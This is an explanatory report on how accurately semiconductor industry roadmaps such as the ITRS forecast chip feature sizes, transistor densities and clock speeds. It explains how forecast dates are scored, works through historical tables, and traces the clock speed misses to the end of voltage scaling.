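# How well semiconductor roadmaps predict hardware milestones, and whether policy can change the dates

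## What is a semiconductor roadmap, and how is a forecast date scored?

A semiconductor roadmap is a published schedule of the technical levels that an industry, company or government expects or wants to reach each year. A typical entry gives the spacing of the finest wires on a chip, or the number of transistors per square millimetre, for a particular year. Equipment makers use roadmaps to plan products, and public agencies use them to plan research budgets. AI forecasters use them too, because training compute (the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model) depends on how good and how plentiful chips will be.

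To judge how far to trust these dates, one has to compare old ones with what happened. The score is the difference between the forecast date and the actual date, but most of the work is in first deciding which event counts as the milestone.

### How chips are made and improved

A chip is a small piece of silicon that carries millions or billions of tiny electrical switches, called transistors, connected by layers of metal wiring on top. Factories make chips by the hundred on round silicon wafers. For each layer, they coat the wafer with a light-sensitive film, project a pattern onto it through a mask (a step called lithography), and then etch away or add material where the pattern left the surface open. Finer patterns increase transistor density, the number of transistors per unit area. *Semiconductor Crises and Roadmaps Rescues* (Gargini, 2023) gives the arithmetic behind decades of progress: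 cutting each side of a transistor by 30 percent reduces its area by about half (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49), so twice as many fit.

The wavelength of the light used to print a chip limits how fine its pattern can be. For years, the shortest wavelength factories could use was 193 nanometres (nm, billionths of a metre). According to IEEE's *International Roadmap for Devices and Systems 2020 Edition* (2020), they printed finer lines by exposing the same layer several times with interlaced patterns, at rising cost. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography uses 13.5 nm light and needs fewer exposures, and chipmakers now rely on it for their most advanced products.

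Smaller transistors also switched faster, so designers could keep raising the clock frequency until heat limited it in the 2000s. Clock frequency is the number of cycles a processor runs each second, measured in gigahertz (GHz). AI processors also depend on high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips beside the processor that supply data fast enough to keep it from sitting idle. A forecast date for a working AI machine therefore has to account for the memory as well as the processor.

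Roadmaps sort this progress into nodes. A node is a generation of manufacturing, named by a length in nanometres. In older roadmaps this length was a real measurement, the half-pitch, which is half the distance between neighbouring parallel lines where they are closest together on the chip. Each full node reduced the half-pitch to roughly 0.7 of its previous value, which produced the series 180, 130, 90, 65, 45. Companies gradually stopped naming nodes after the half-pitch and eventually just multiplied the previous name by 0.7. IEEE put the tightest metal pitch of 2020's "5 nm" chips at 36 nm, which gives a half-pitch of 18 nm, so anyone scoring a forecast has to find the measured length instead of relying on the name.

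### Who writes roadmaps

Companies publish roadmaps for their own products. TSMC, the Taiwanese contract manufacturer, publishes one for its upcoming nodes. Research institutes also publish them, and TrendForce (2026) reported that imec, in Belgium, issued one in July 2026 that runs to 2038. Governments sometimes commission them. The roadmaps with the longest record come from companies across the industry working together.

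That line began with workshops in 1987 and 1988 at SEMATECH, a research consortium of US chip companies and the federal government, according to *International Technology Roadmaps* (Spencer and Seidel, 2004), an account by two SEMATECH insiders. In November 1992 the Semiconductor Industry Association, the US trade body, brought some 200 people to Irving, Texas, to draw up a roadmap to 2007. This became the National Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (NTRS), with further editions in 1994 and 1997. In 1998 the association invited its counterparts in Europe, Japan, Korea and Taiwan to join, and the roadmap became the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS), which ran until 2015. Its successor, the International Roadmap for Devices and Systems (IRDS), started in May 2016 under the engineers' association IEEE. It looks 15 years ahead and has a broader scope that includes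 whole systems, according to IEEE's *What is the IRDS?* The newest edition on IEEE's *IRDS Roadmap* list is the 2025 Update.

### Inside an ITRS table

Near-term years in an ITRS table each get a column, and the long term gets one column every three years. These rows come from the ITRS's *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors 2001 Edition* (2001), with all lengths in nanometres:

| Year of production | 2001 | 2002 | 2003 | 2004 | 2005 | 2006 | 2007 | 2010 | 2013 | 2016 |
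|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRAM half-pitch | 130 | 115 | 100 | 90 | 80 | 70 | 65 | 45 | 32 | 22 |
| Processor half-pitch | 150 | 130 | 107 | 90 | 80 | 70 | 65 | 45 | 32 | 22 |
| Processor gate length (physical) | 65 | 53 | 45 | 37 | 32 | 28 | 25 | 18 | 13 | 9 |

DRAM is the standard main memory of a computer. Its lines were the closest together, so the DRAM row gave the node its name. The gate is the part of a transistor that turns it on and off, and in the "130 nm" year a processor's gates were to be half that length. A scorer therefore has to pick one row and stay with it, though the same label may refer to different measurements in different editions. HPCwire's *IEEE Releases Expansive 2018 Roadmap for Devices and Systems* (2019) reproduces a note that the 2018 IRDS redefined DRAM half-pitch, deriving it from the area of a memory cell.

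A roadmap table with hundreds of numbers may contain only a handful of independent forecasts. A central committee set the headline rows, and the figures between one node and the next were often just interpolated. Specialist working groups then tied their own rows to a headline row, so if the committee moved the half-pitch by a year, dozens of other requirements moved with it by default. A success rate calculated over all the cells would therefore make the evidence look much stronger than it is. The long-term columns are also coarse. The committee conceded that its best estimate could fall between two of them, so a one-year miss there means little.

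The colour of each cell in a roadmap table shows how confident the forecast is. White means that manufacturers know a solution and are refining it, yellow that they know one, and red that nobody has a solution fit for manufacturing. Engineers called the point where the red begins the "Red Brick Wall". In 1999 the committee thought the industry might hit it by 2005, and in 2001 it thought 2003 was possible. The experts expected the industry to reach some red values eventually, perhaps late, but thought it would never reach others or would find a way around them. The ITRS warns that treating every number as certain regardless of colour "would be a serious mistake". It seems fairer to score the red cells separately. Dropping them would remove the long-range forecasts, since in most tables the red cells began within five years.

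### What counts as production

The "year of production" at the head of each column is the year when shipments from a site using production tooling first exceed 10,000 units a month. In the 2000 update of the tables, *Overall Roadmap Technology Characteristics*, the International Roadmap Committee kept this rule and added the condition that a second company must start production within three months.

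The glossary of the 2001 edition lists two stages before production. Demonstration is the year the leading manufacturer shows a working sample, typically at a conference. Introduction is the year key customers get engineering samples, numbering fewer than a thousand. The one-gigabit DRAM chip was demonstrated in 1997, and the roadmap put its introduction in 1999 and its production in 2003. If the 2003 production forecast were scored by the first working sample, the chip would appear to have arrived six years early, although nobody could have bought one in 1997.

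Looser rules of this kind are common outside the ITRS. Tom's Hardware's *Imec Reveals Sub-1nm Transistor Roadmap, 3D-Stacked CMOS 2.0 Plans* says Samsung shipped the first products with gate-all-around transistors, a newer design in which the gate surrounds the channel, but made them on a low-volume process that was never meant for mass production. The high-volume version was due in 2024. Gargini, who chairs the IRDS, dates the introduction of EUV into manufacturing to 2017, whereas the 2020 IEEE roadmap, also produced under his chairmanship, says EUV reached high-volume manufacturing in 2019. Imec's roadmap lists the coming A14 generation under 2028. TSMC plans to begin volume production of A14 late that year, and Tom's Hardware's *Imec's 2026 roadmap details 0.3nm nodes by 2038* (2026) takes this to mean that the real ramp will come in 2029. Wccftech's *Sub-1nm Process Node Technology Won't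 Arrive Till 2034* cautions that imec's years are not production dates.

The ITRS threshold of 10,000 chips is low. The 2001 edition gives the example of a factory that starts 20,000 wafers a month, each with 430 chips of 140 square millimetres. With 70 percent of the chips working, the factory produces about six million a month. At that yield, 10,000 chips need only 33 wafers. According to the ITRS, going from the first few wafers to full capacity takes nine to twelve months, so "production" marks the start of supply and is a poor guide to when there are enough chips to matter.

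### Forecasts, targets and three kinds of date

The ITRS tables mixed forecasts, which are claims about what will happen, with targets, which are levels that somebody wants to reach. The ITRS presented them as the industry's "best current estimate" of its research needs and also as a document written "in the spirit of a challenge". The tables started from what the industry would have to develop to stay on Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles every 18 months to two years. The central committee used its headline rows to push working groups that it expected to be too cautious. In 2000 it had three scenarios for the nodes after 2001 and based the published tables on the one it labelled "most aggressive".

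A federal advisory committee on semiconductors set a date that was more clearly a target. Its MicroTech 2000 workshop in April 1991 examined how the United States could have a 0.12-micron (120 nm) manufacturing process by 2000, earlier than forecasts at the time. The industry's 1992 roadmap put the same feature size in 2004. Part of the four-year gap may come from what each counted as meeting the date, since MicroTech aimed at engineering samples and early production. But Spencer and Seidel recall that people in the industry generally believed the faster schedule was possible and doubted that it was worth the money. Missing the 2000 date would therefore be better evidence about willingness to pay than about foresight. Willingness to pay and foresight are harder to separate for the ITRS, especially because every firm could read its dates and had a reason to try to beat them.

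A date also depends on whose milestone it describes. The world-first date is the year in which any producer anywhere first reaches a level in volume production. Like the ITRS definition, it requires volume production, but it doesn't require a second company, because a leader whose nearest rival is a year behind would otherwise have no date. The ITRS tables concern only this kind of date, because the ITRS defines them as forecasts of the earliest introduction of leading-edge technology. The national date is the year in which producers in a given country first reach that level in volume production. The volume date is the year in which a country or company has a stated quantity of chips or computing power, so it is meaningless unless the quantity is given. A country that imports chips can reach its volume date long before its national date, or may never have a national date.

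Judging whether a subsidy or export control changed the date of a milestone requires a counterfactual, an estimate of when the milestone would have come without the policy. A roadmap cannot provide that estimate. A country may miss its published schedule by three years and still reach the milestone earlier than it would have without a subsidy.

### From a miss to a number of years

Where both years are known, the score is

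date error = realised year − forecast year

A positive error is called a slip, and a negative error is called a pull-in. Engineers also use these terms when a new edition changes a forecast date before the milestone is reached. For example, the 1999 ITRS forecast the 130 nm node for 2002, and the 2000 update pulled it in to 2001. Each edition is best scored as a separate forecast with its own lead time. Otherwise, an accurate revision made shortly before the milestone can hide the errors in earlier editions.

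Often only levels are known: the roadmap gave a density for some year, and the chips of that year fell short by a factor r. If density grows by a factor g each year, the wait is the number of years d for which g multiplied by itself d times equals r. Taking logarithms gives

delay = ln(r) / ln(g)

For a length that shrinks, such as half-pitch, r is the realised length divided by the forecast length, and g is each year's length divided by the next year's, so g is above 1.

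Suppose a 2008 roadmap forecasts that chips with 100 million transistors per square millimetre will enter production in 2016. The first working sample then appears in 2013, customers get engineering samples in 2016, and one manufacturer passes 10,000 units a month in 2018, followed soon after by a second.

| Event taken as the milestone | Year | Date error |
|---|---|---|
| Working sample at a conference | 2013 | −3 |
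| Engineering samples to customers | 2016 | 0 |
| More than 10,000 units a month | 2018 | +2 |

The same forecast is early, exact or late depending on which row is used to score it. Only the last row uses the milestone that the roadmap forecast, so the error is two years. A country with no such factory imports its first million of these chips in 2019 (its volume date) and makes its own in 2022 (its national date). Neither date counts as an error for a roadmap that forecast only the world-first date.

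Now suppose the 2018 date is missing, and the only known fact is that the densest chips in production in 2016 had 50 million transistors per square millimetre. The shortfall factor r is 2. If density was growing by 41 percent a year, the delay is ln(2)/ln(1.41), or two years, which agrees with the direct count. At 26 percent a year it would be three years, and at 5 percent about fourteen. If growth has stopped, g is 1, and the formula gives no finite answer. The delay depends on growth after the forecast year, but a scorer usually has only the growth before it, so the conversion is least reliable when the growth rate is changing.

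If one milestone arrives three years late and another three years early, their average error is zero, so the mean should be reported with the typical size of the errors, ignoring their sign. Roadmap dates are mostly whole years, so an error of one year can be little more than rounding. Milestones that nobody has reached yet should also be counted. If a level forecast for 2020 still hasn't been reached in 2026, the error is at least six years, and leaving it out would make the roadmap look more accurate by removing its worst misses.

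## How accurate were the forecasts of feature size and transistor density?

The industry reached the feature sizes in the early 1990s roadmaps ahead of schedule, and its lead grew with each node to two or three years. Forecasts made after 2000 were more accurate, but by 2020 the industry had fallen about two years behind them. Forecasts of transistor density are harder to score, because density depends on circuit layout as well as feature size. The actual dates used here are when each milestone was first reached anywhere in the world, and up to the mid-2000s they are mostly for DRAM.

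### The forecasts of the 1990s

The 1992 and 1994 roadmaps both assumed a new node every three years, which had been the pace since the mid-1970s. The tables that Spencer and Seidel reproduce give the same years in both editions: 250 nm in 1998, 180 nm in 2001 and the next node in 2004. That last node was listed as 120 nm in 1992 and 130 nm in 1994, a difference of about half a year's progress at the pace of the time. In 1994 many experts doubted that the industry could keep up even the three-year pace, but the coordinating group kept it because the participants had not agreed on an alternative.

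The industry then sped up. The ITRS's *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors* (2001) dates 250 nm to 1997, 180 nm to 1999 and 130 nm to 2001. By those dates, the forecasts were one, two and three years too cautious, respectively. The *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors* (2005) dates all three nodes one year later, because in 2003 DRAM manufacturers supplied data on when their production had actually ramped up.

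| Node | Forecast of 1992 and 1994 | Year in the 2001 edition | Date error | Year in the 2005 edition | Date error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 nm | 1998 | 1997 | −1 | 1998 | 0 |
| 180 nm | 2001 | 1999 | −2 | 2000 | −1 |
| 130 nm | 2004 | 2001 | −3 | 2002 | −2 |

It is unclear which record to use. The 2001 date for 130 nm was partly a forecast, because the committee expected the two-year pace to continue. The 2003 data use a stricter definition of production than the early roadmaps did. They count a chip as in production only once customers have approved it for shipment, which can take up to a year after they receive samples. The 1992 dates referred to the start of production and the 1994 dates to the first DRAM shipment, so the looser record may be closer to what the forecasters meant. It seems safest to say that the early roadmaps were, on average, one to two years too cautious for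 these three nodes.

In both records, each successive node arrived another year earlier than forecast, because the forecasters assumed three years between nodes and the actual interval was two. An accurate forecast for the next node was therefore no evidence that the forecast for the one after it would be accurate. The 1994 roadmap forecast 100 nm for 2007, but on the trend line in the 2005 edition, the industry reached it in 2003, four years early.

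### A slowdown forecast too soon

The committee kept revising its dates to reflect recent developments, but still expected a return to a three-year cycle. The 1999 edition moved 180 nm a year earlier, to 1999, left 130 nm in 2002, and assumed three-year steps after that. *Overall Roadmap Technology Characteristics* explains that a year later the committee concluded the two-year pace would last until 2001 and moved 130 nm to that year. All of its scenarios for later nodes returned to a three-year cycle. The 2001 edition also forecast a return to three years, though it mentioned that dates could move up by another year.

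| Source of the date | 180 nm | 130 nm | 90 nm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 roadmap | 2001 | 2004 | – |
| 1999 edition | 1999 | 2002 | – |
| 2000 update | 1999 | 2001 | 2004 |
| 2001 edition | 1999 | 2001 | 2004 |
| Manufacturers' data, in the 2005 edition | 2000 | 2002 | 2004 |

According to the manufacturers' data, the 1999 edition correctly forecast 130 nm for 2002, but the committee later moved the date to 2001, a year too early. The 2001 edition's forecast of 90 nm in 2004 was right only because the next step took two years instead of the expected three, which cancelled out the error in the 130 nm date.

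The forecasts were less accurate for processors than for memory. The 2001 edition predicted that processors would reach a 90 nm half-pitch in 2004 and match DRAM from that year on. The 2005 edition puts processors at 90 nm in 2005 and doesn't expect them to match DRAM until 2010. Part of this delay may be due to a change in definition, because the committee changed which lines it measured on a processor between the two editions.

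As in the 1990s, but on a smaller scale, the committee moved its forecast for flash memory to an earlier date. In 2005 it expected flash to slow to a three-year cycle after 2006 and to reach 45 nm in 2009. The ITRS (2007) extended the two-year cycle to 2008 and moved the 45 nm date from 2009 to 2008, again with a three-year cycle to follow.

For DRAM, the slowdown did seem to come after 2004. The 2005 edition forecast 65 nm for 2007, and the 2007 edition still listed DRAM at 65 nm for that year, with processors at 68 nm. The 2007 edition's latest survey of manufacturers suggested that DRAM had been following a cycle closer to the processors' two and a half years, which would make the slowdown more gradual than the tables imply.

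A much longer test uses the half-pitch of 18 nm that follows from the IEEE roadmap's figure for the "5 nm" chips of 2020. Both the 2005 and the 2007 editions put 18 nm in 2018 for processors, and 14 nm in 2020. Comparing the dates gives a slip of two years, or less if somebody had reached 18 nm before 2020. Comparing the levels gives nearly the same answer. The forecast half-pitch shrank by a factor of 1.12 a year, so

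delay = ln(18/14) / ln(1.12) ≈ 2.2 years

The old and new figures may not refer to the same layer of wiring, so this comparison could be off by a year or so. The error is still small for a forecast made 13 to 15 years ahead, and the forecast was more accurate than the committee claimed it would be. The 2005 ITRS describes itself as "not so much a forecasting exercise" as a guide to where research should go.

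The three-year cycle also looks much more accurate over this longer period. The 2005 edition records 180 nm for processors in 2000, and going from 180 to 18 nm in 20 years means one 0.7 step roughly every three years. The committee was therefore about right on the long-run pace but wrong about when the slowdown would start, which it had already forecast for the years after 1999.

These first-production dates also predicted fairly well when the whole industry would move to a new generation. Capacity statistics in the 2005 edition show that each new generation accounted for 20 to 30 percent of the world's chipmaking capacity within a year of first production, and that the two newest generations together grew to nearly half within two to three years. In that period, a generation that arrived a year early therefore reached a large share of capacity about a year early.

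### How node names came apart from lengths

From the mid-1970s to the mid-1990s, one number could describe the state of the industry. Every three years a new DRAM generation held four times as many bits and had 0.7 times the half-pitch, and logic chips advanced at the same pace. By 2005, DRAM, processors and flash each followed their own cycle. The 2005 ITRS dropped the term "technology node", partly because companies kept announcing "node acceleration" in press releases without defining what had accelerated. The 2007 ITRS also removed DRAM half-pitch from its standard table headings, leaving only the year.

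Rounding had already caused problems when node names still referred to physical lengths. The 1999 edition listed 100, 70, 50 and 35 nm after 130 nm, although 0.7 × 130 is 91. In 2000 the committee corrected the series to 90, 65 and so on, and also moved 130 nm a year earlier. It described the combined result as moving the nodes below 100 nm two years earlier, but about half of that shift came from correcting the rounding.

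Some regions kept using the old labels, with 100 nm in 2003, 70 nm in 2006 and 50 nm in 2009, while the main tables listed 65 nm in 2007 and 45 nm in 2010. Both series lie on the same trend line, so a company at "70 nm" in 2006 was no further ahead than one at "65 nm" in 2007. Comparing a forecast from one series with an outcome from the other can falsely suggest that a milestone came a year late or early.

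The node names that companies used later drifted much further from any measured dimension. Between 2000 and 2020 the names went from 180 nm to 5 nm, a factor of 36, or ten steps if each step multiplies the size by 0.7. The half-pitch went from 180 nm to 18 nm, a factor of 10, or about six and a half steps. The names therefore advanced one step every two years, while the half-pitch took about three years per step.

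| | 2000 | 2020 | Reduction | Years per 0.7 step | Density gain if it follows the square |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Node name | 180 nm | 5 nm | 36-fold | 2.0 | 1,296-fold |
| Processor half-pitch | 180 nm | 18 nm | 10-fold | 3.1 | 100-fold |

The 2005 edition of the roadmap forecast a half-pitch of 14 nm for 2020. The industry seems to have beaten that forecast by a wide margin if we go by the name "5 nm", but the actual half-pitch on the chip was 18 nm, about two years behind the forecast.

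As the last column also shows, treating a node name as a length could lead an estimate of computing hardware to put thirteen times as many transistors on the chip as the change in half-pitch alone allows. The true gain is probably between the two figures, because designers also learned to fit a circuit into fewer line-widths, which half-pitch doesn't measure.

### Density in memory chips

The ITRS calculated the area of a DRAM cell, which stores one bit, as

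cell area = a × f²

where f is the half-pitch and a, the cell area factor, is the number of half-pitch squares that the cell covers. A forecast of density is therefore two forecasts, one about lithography and one about design, and either can fail alone.

The design forecast for DRAM was too optimistic. The 2001 ITRS forecast that the cell area factor a would fall from 8 to 6 in 2003 and to 4 in 2011. In the 2005 edition it stays at 8 until 2007, falls to 6 in 2008 and never reaches 4. Both editions give a half-pitch of 22 nm for 2016, but the 2005 edition's density forecast for that year is about a third lower, at 18.5 billion bits per square centimetre instead of 28.9 billion. Density grows by roughly 26 percent a year in the tables, so the reduction amounts to a two-year delay. About nine months of that delay had already occurred by 2005. Both editions give a DRAM half-pitch of 80 nm for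 that year, but the older one forecast a density of 1.46 billion bits per square centimetre and the newer one gives 1.22 billion.

The 1992 roadmap was several years too optimistic about the capacity of memory chips and too cautious about their density. It forecast chips of 4 gigabits in 2004, each covering 700 square millimetres. According to the 2005 edition, the chip in volume production that year held 1 gigabit and covered 88 square millimetres. It had a quarter of the forecast capacity but about twice as many bits per square centimetre (1.22 billion against 0.61 billion), because manufacturers had used the finer lines to make small, cheap chips instead of huge ones. Estimates of future AI hardware can therefore get the number of transistors per chip wrong even when the density forecast is correct.

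### Density in processors

Early forecasts of transistor density in processors were far too low. The 1994 roadmap forecast 13 million logic transistors per square centimetre for 2001. The 2001 edition, which used a model newly updated to match the latest chips, gives 38.6 million for that year, about three times as many. Under the 1994 forecast, density would not have reached that level until about 2006, so the milestone came about five years early (a date error of about minus five years). Finer lines in 2001 (130 nm instead of the forecast 180 nm) explain a factor of 1.9 at most. The rest must come from tighter layouts or a change in how the roadmap counted transistors. The 1994 forecast was closer for cache, the fast memory on the processor itself. It gave 20 million bits per square centimetre, or about 120 million transistors at six per bit, compared with 184 million in the 2001 edition.

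The 2001 edition then forecast densities for the next 15 years. Half-pitches are for DRAM, and densities are in millions of transistors per square centimetre.

| Year | 2001 | 2004 | 2007 | 2010 | 2013 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-pitch (nm) | 130 | 90 | 65 | 45 | 32 | 22 |
| High-performance processor, whole chip | 89 | 178 | 357 | 714 | 1,427 | 2,854 |
| Processor logic alone | 39 | 77 | 154 | 309 | 617 | 1,235 |
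| Processor cache alone | 184 | 393 | 827 | 1,718 | 3,532 | 7,208 |

The whole-chip row mostly restates the half-pitch row. The committee fixed the size of a high-performance processor at 310 square millimetres and assumed that the number of transistors would double with each node. It expected nearly all of the gain to come from finer lines and little from design, so the space taken up by a logic gate, measured in half-pitches, would stay constant.

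The 2001 edition forecast a half-pitch of 80 nm for processors in 2005, but the 2005 edition lists 90 nm. With the old layout assumption, logic density would have been about a fifth lower. Instead, the 2005 edition reduces the area factor of a logic gate from 320 to 254 and keeps the density at 97 million. It is hard to tell whether designers had really saved that much space or the committee adjusted the factor to make the table's rows consistent. Either way, the two editions' agreement on density is weak evidence that the forecast was accurate.

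Shipped chips provide a better test. Nvidia's P100, a graphics processor for data centres introduced in 2016, has about 15 billion transistors on 610 square millimetres. That is 15,000 / 6.1, or roughly 2,460 million per square centimetre, which is 14 percent below the forecast of 2,854 million for that year. The forecast doubles every three years, a growth factor of 1.26 a year, so

delay = ln(2,854/2,460) / ln(1.26) ≈ 0.64 years

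or about eight months. For a forecast made 15 years earlier, this is a remarkably small error. It comes from one product of one company, though, and the ITRS rule asks for two companies in production.

Using a graphics chip for the comparison also makes the forecast look more accurate. Such a chip consists largely of many copies of the same small arithmetic units, which run at moderate clock frequencies and pack tightly. The forecast was for high-performance processors of the kind used in servers, whose designers accept lower density in exchange for speed by using larger transistors and leaving more room for wiring. A server processor from the same year would therefore probably be less dense. At the roadmap's rate of improvement, a processor with 70 percent of the forecast density would be a year and a half late, and one with half the forecast density would be three years late.

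However, the comparison also depends on the mix of logic and cache. The committee's model of a high-performance processor started in 1999 with a core of 25 million transistors and 2 megabytes of cache. At six transistors per bit, the cache has about 100 million transistors, or four-fifths of the total. The committee expected cache to be almost six times as dense as logic by 2016, so a chip with less cache has a lower density even if the manufacturing process is exactly as good as forecast. Graphics chips such as the P100 usually consist mostly of logic. The P100 has twice the density forecast for logic, which would make it about three years early.

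The P100 was therefore eight months late or three years early, depending on which row is the fairer comparison, and a server processor might be later than either. This spread comes more from the choice of products than from the manufacturing process. A density forecast is only useful for AI hardware if it specifies the kind of chip, its size and its share of cache. The 2001 edition specified all three, but for a processor very different from the chips that later trained AI models.

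## Why did the clock speed forecasts fail?

In 2001 the ITRS forecast that processors would run at nearly 29 GHz by 2016, but the fastest ones on sale in 2016 ran at about 5 GHz. The forecasters had assumed that processors could keep using nearly all the speed that smaller transistors offered. But faster switching produces more heat unless the voltage also falls, and by the mid-2000s the voltage had almost stopped falling.

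### Forecast and shipped speeds

The table below compares the clock speeds forecast in the ITRS's *Executive Summary* (2001) with those of processors on sale in the same years, in GHz. Newer desktop processors have a base speed, which they can sustain under heavy load, and a boost speed, which they reach for short periods when they are cool enough. IBM's processors for large servers and mainframes have the highest sustained speeds.

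| Year | 2001 forecast | A fast desktop processor | IBM server or mainframe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 1.7 | 2.0 (Pentium 4) | – |
| 2005 | 5.2 | 3.8 (Pentium 4) | – |
| 2007 | 6.7 | 3.0 (Core 2 Extreme) | 4.7 (POWER6) |
| 2010 | 11.5 | 3.6, boost 3.9 (Core i5-680) | 5.2 (z196) |
| 2013 | 19.3 | 4.7, boost 5.0 (AMD FX-9590) | 5.5 (zEC12) |
| 2016 | 28.8 | 4.0, boost 4.2 (Core i7-6700K) | 5.0 (z13) |

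IBM's z196 mainframe processor reached 5.2 GHz in 2010, five years after the forecast date of 2005. Mainframes sell in small numbers, so the z196 may not meet the ITRS rule, which requires 10,000 chips a month and a second company close behind. Intel's desktop processors passed 5.2 GHz in 2020, though only in boost. By that measure, the date error would be 15 years. The 6.7 GHz forecast for 2007 was off by at least 17 years, since Intel's fastest desktop processor of 2024 peaked at 6.2 GHz.

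The ITRS labels this row "on-chip local clock", but its *System Drivers* (2005), in which the design working group explains its model, describes the figure as the maximum global clock frequency, which is the advertised speed. A very literal reading of the label would instead count the small arithmetic units inside the Pentium 4, which ran at twice the chip's advertised speed, and the industry would then have met the 2005 forecast early.

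The previous forecast was closer. *Processor technology pace may slightly accelerate in 2001 technology roadmap* (Robertson, 2001) lists the forecast speeds in effect at the time and attributes them to the 1999 edition, though they may include changes from the 2000 update.

| Year | 1999 edition | 2001 edition | Fastest Pentium 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 2.1 | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| 2002 | 2.5 | 2.3 | 3.1 |
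| 2003 | 2.9 | 3.1 | 3.2 |
| 2004 | 3.5 | 4.0 | 3.8 |
| 2005 | 4.15 | 5.2 | 3.8 |

For 2005, the older forecast was 9 percent too high and the newer one 36 percent too high. Both were too low for 2002 and 2003, so anyone checking the roadmap in 2003 would have concluded that it was too cautious, as it had been for feature sizes in the 1990s. In July 2001 Robert Doering, a deputy leader of the ITRS, told Robertson that the new edition might raise processor figures slightly, but the final version raised the 2005 speed by a quarter. Although the older edition didn't predict the end of the trend either, it was closer because it assumed slower growth, about 19 percent a year.

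A growth rate of 41 percent a year has also circulated for the 2001 edition, but the original table contradicts it. The forecast rises from 1,684 to 28,751 megahertz over 15 years:

annual growth = (28,751 / 1,684)^(1/15) ≈ 1.21

That is an average of 21 percent a year, with growth of 32 percent a year until 2005 and about 17 percent a year after that. No year reaches 41 percent. The 41 percent figure probably comes from an older rule of thumb that clock frequency doubles with each two-year generation, which works out to 41 percent a year.

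### Where the doubling came from

A processor works in steps, and in each clock cycle signals have to pass through a chain of logic gates before the next cycle begins. The frequency is therefore

f = 1 / (n × t)

where t is the time one gate takes to switch and n is the number of gate delays in a cycle. The ITRS measures n in delays of a standard inverter, the simplest logic gate, with a load equal to four times its own input. If such an inverter takes 17.7 trillionths of a second and a cycle contains 12 delays, the processor runs at 4.7 GHz. With 32 delays per cycle, the same transistors would give less than 1.8 GHz.

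According to the 2005 ITRS, clock frequency had historically doubled with each generation. Faster transistors contributed a factor of about 1.4, and fewer gates per cycle contributed another 1.4. A cycle had about 32 gate delays at the 180 nm node and 24 to 26 at 130 nm. This reduction is a factor of only 1.2 to 1.3, so the gain from fewer gates per cycle may already have been shrinking.

Designers reduced n by lengthening the pipeline, dividing the work on each instruction into more and shorter stages so that the clock could tick faster. But every stage needs a storage circuit to hold its result, and that circuit takes two to three delays. This takes up less than a tenth of a 32-delay cycle, but between a sixth and a quarter of a 12-delay cycle. The ITRS also put the minimum cycle at six to eight delays, below which the chip cannot generate a clean clock pulse.

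A longer pipeline also wastes more work when the processor guesses wrong. Processors guess which instructions a program will need next, and after a wrong guess they have to discard everything that followed it into the pipeline. Real World Tech's *Revisiting the FO4 Metric* describes research that found processors perform best with six to eight delays of logic per stage. With less logic per stage, the clock still speeds up, but the processor gets less done.

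The ITRS allowed for this limit. For the 2001 edition, according to the ITRS's *Design* (2001), the design group built new models of clock frequency, in which n stopped falling at 16. These assumptions nearly reproduce the published forecast. If transistors get 17 percent faster each year and n falls from 26 to 16 between 2001 and 2005, the clock speeds up by

1.17⁴ × 26/16 ≈ 3.0

The figure in the table is 3.1. After 2005 only the transistors contribute to growth, which is why it is 17 percent in the later columns. The forecasters had therefore predicted that half of the old doubling would end, and roughly when.

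In 2005 the group decided that designers could get down to 12 delays after all, which allows a clock a third faster with the same transistors. By then the market was moving away from faster clocks. Intel had cancelled its planned 4 GHz Pentium 4 in October 2004, and its fastest desktop processor stayed at 3.8 GHz.

### Why heat limited the other half

The remaining factor of 1.4 depended on Dennard scaling, named after Robert Dennard, an IBM engineer who described it with colleagues in 1974. If engineers shrink a transistor and its voltage in the same proportion, it switches faster and the chip gets no hotter. The power that a chip uses for switching is approximately

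power ≈ a × C × V² × f

where a is the share of transistors that switch in a cycle, C is their total capacitance (how much charge they need per volt), V is the supply voltage and f is the clock frequency. When all lengths shrink to 0.7 of their previous value, the capacitance of each transistor also falls to 0.7. If voltage falls to 0.7 and frequency rises by 1.4, each transistor uses about half the power and takes up half the area, so power per unit area stays the same.

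The industry had not been following this rule. The 2005 ITRS puts the historical change in voltage at 0.85 per generation instead of 0.7, and the change in frequency at 2 instead of 1.4. Putting different values into the formula gives the change in heat per unit area with each generation:

| Case | Voltage | Frequency | Power per unit area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dennard scaling | × 0.7 | × 1.4 | × 1.0 |
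| Historical practice | × 0.85 | × 2 | × 2.1 |
| Fixed voltage, faster clock | × 1 | × 1.4 | × 2.0 |
| Fixed voltage, same clock | × 1 | × 1 | × 1.4 |

Power density had therefore been doubling with each generation, which was manageable only while chips produced far less heat than cheap cooling could remove. The last row shows how serious the problem became. Once the voltage stops falling, a denser chip gets hotter even at the same clock speed, unless fewer of its transistors switch at once.

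Leakage kept the supply voltage from falling. A transistor lets a little current through even when it is off, and this current grows roughly tenfold for every tenth of a volt by which engineers lower the threshold, the voltage at which the transistor turns on. The effect depends on temperature and doesn't shrink with the transistor, an exception that Dennard and his colleagues had pointed out in 1974. Because the supply voltage has to stay well above the threshold for fast switching, the limit on lowering the threshold also limited the supply voltage. Current also began to leak through the insulating layer under the gate, which had become only a few atoms thick. From 2007, new insulating materials largely solved this problem, but they didn't stop the leakage through transistors that were switched off.

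The voltage forecasts in the 2001 ITRS were as optimistic as the clock speed forecasts. The supply voltage of high-performance processors was forecast to fall from 1.1 volts in 2001 to 0.7 in 2007 and 0.4 in 2016. According to the ITRS's *Executive Summary* (2007), it was still 1.1 volts in 2007 and would be 0.8 in 2016. Under the 2001 forecast, these processors would reach 0.5 volts by 2013. Under the 2007 forecast, they would not reach it before the end of 2022, a slip of more than nine years.

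Power is proportional to the square of the voltage, so a chip running at 1.1 volts instead of 0.7 uses (1.1/0.7)² ≈ 2.5 times as much power at the same clock speed. A chip that stays just within its power limit at 6.7 GHz and 0.7 volts would have to slow down to about 2.7 GHz at 1.1 volts. This estimate ignores leakage and any savings from better design, but it is close to the 3 GHz of Intel's fast desktop processors in 2007.

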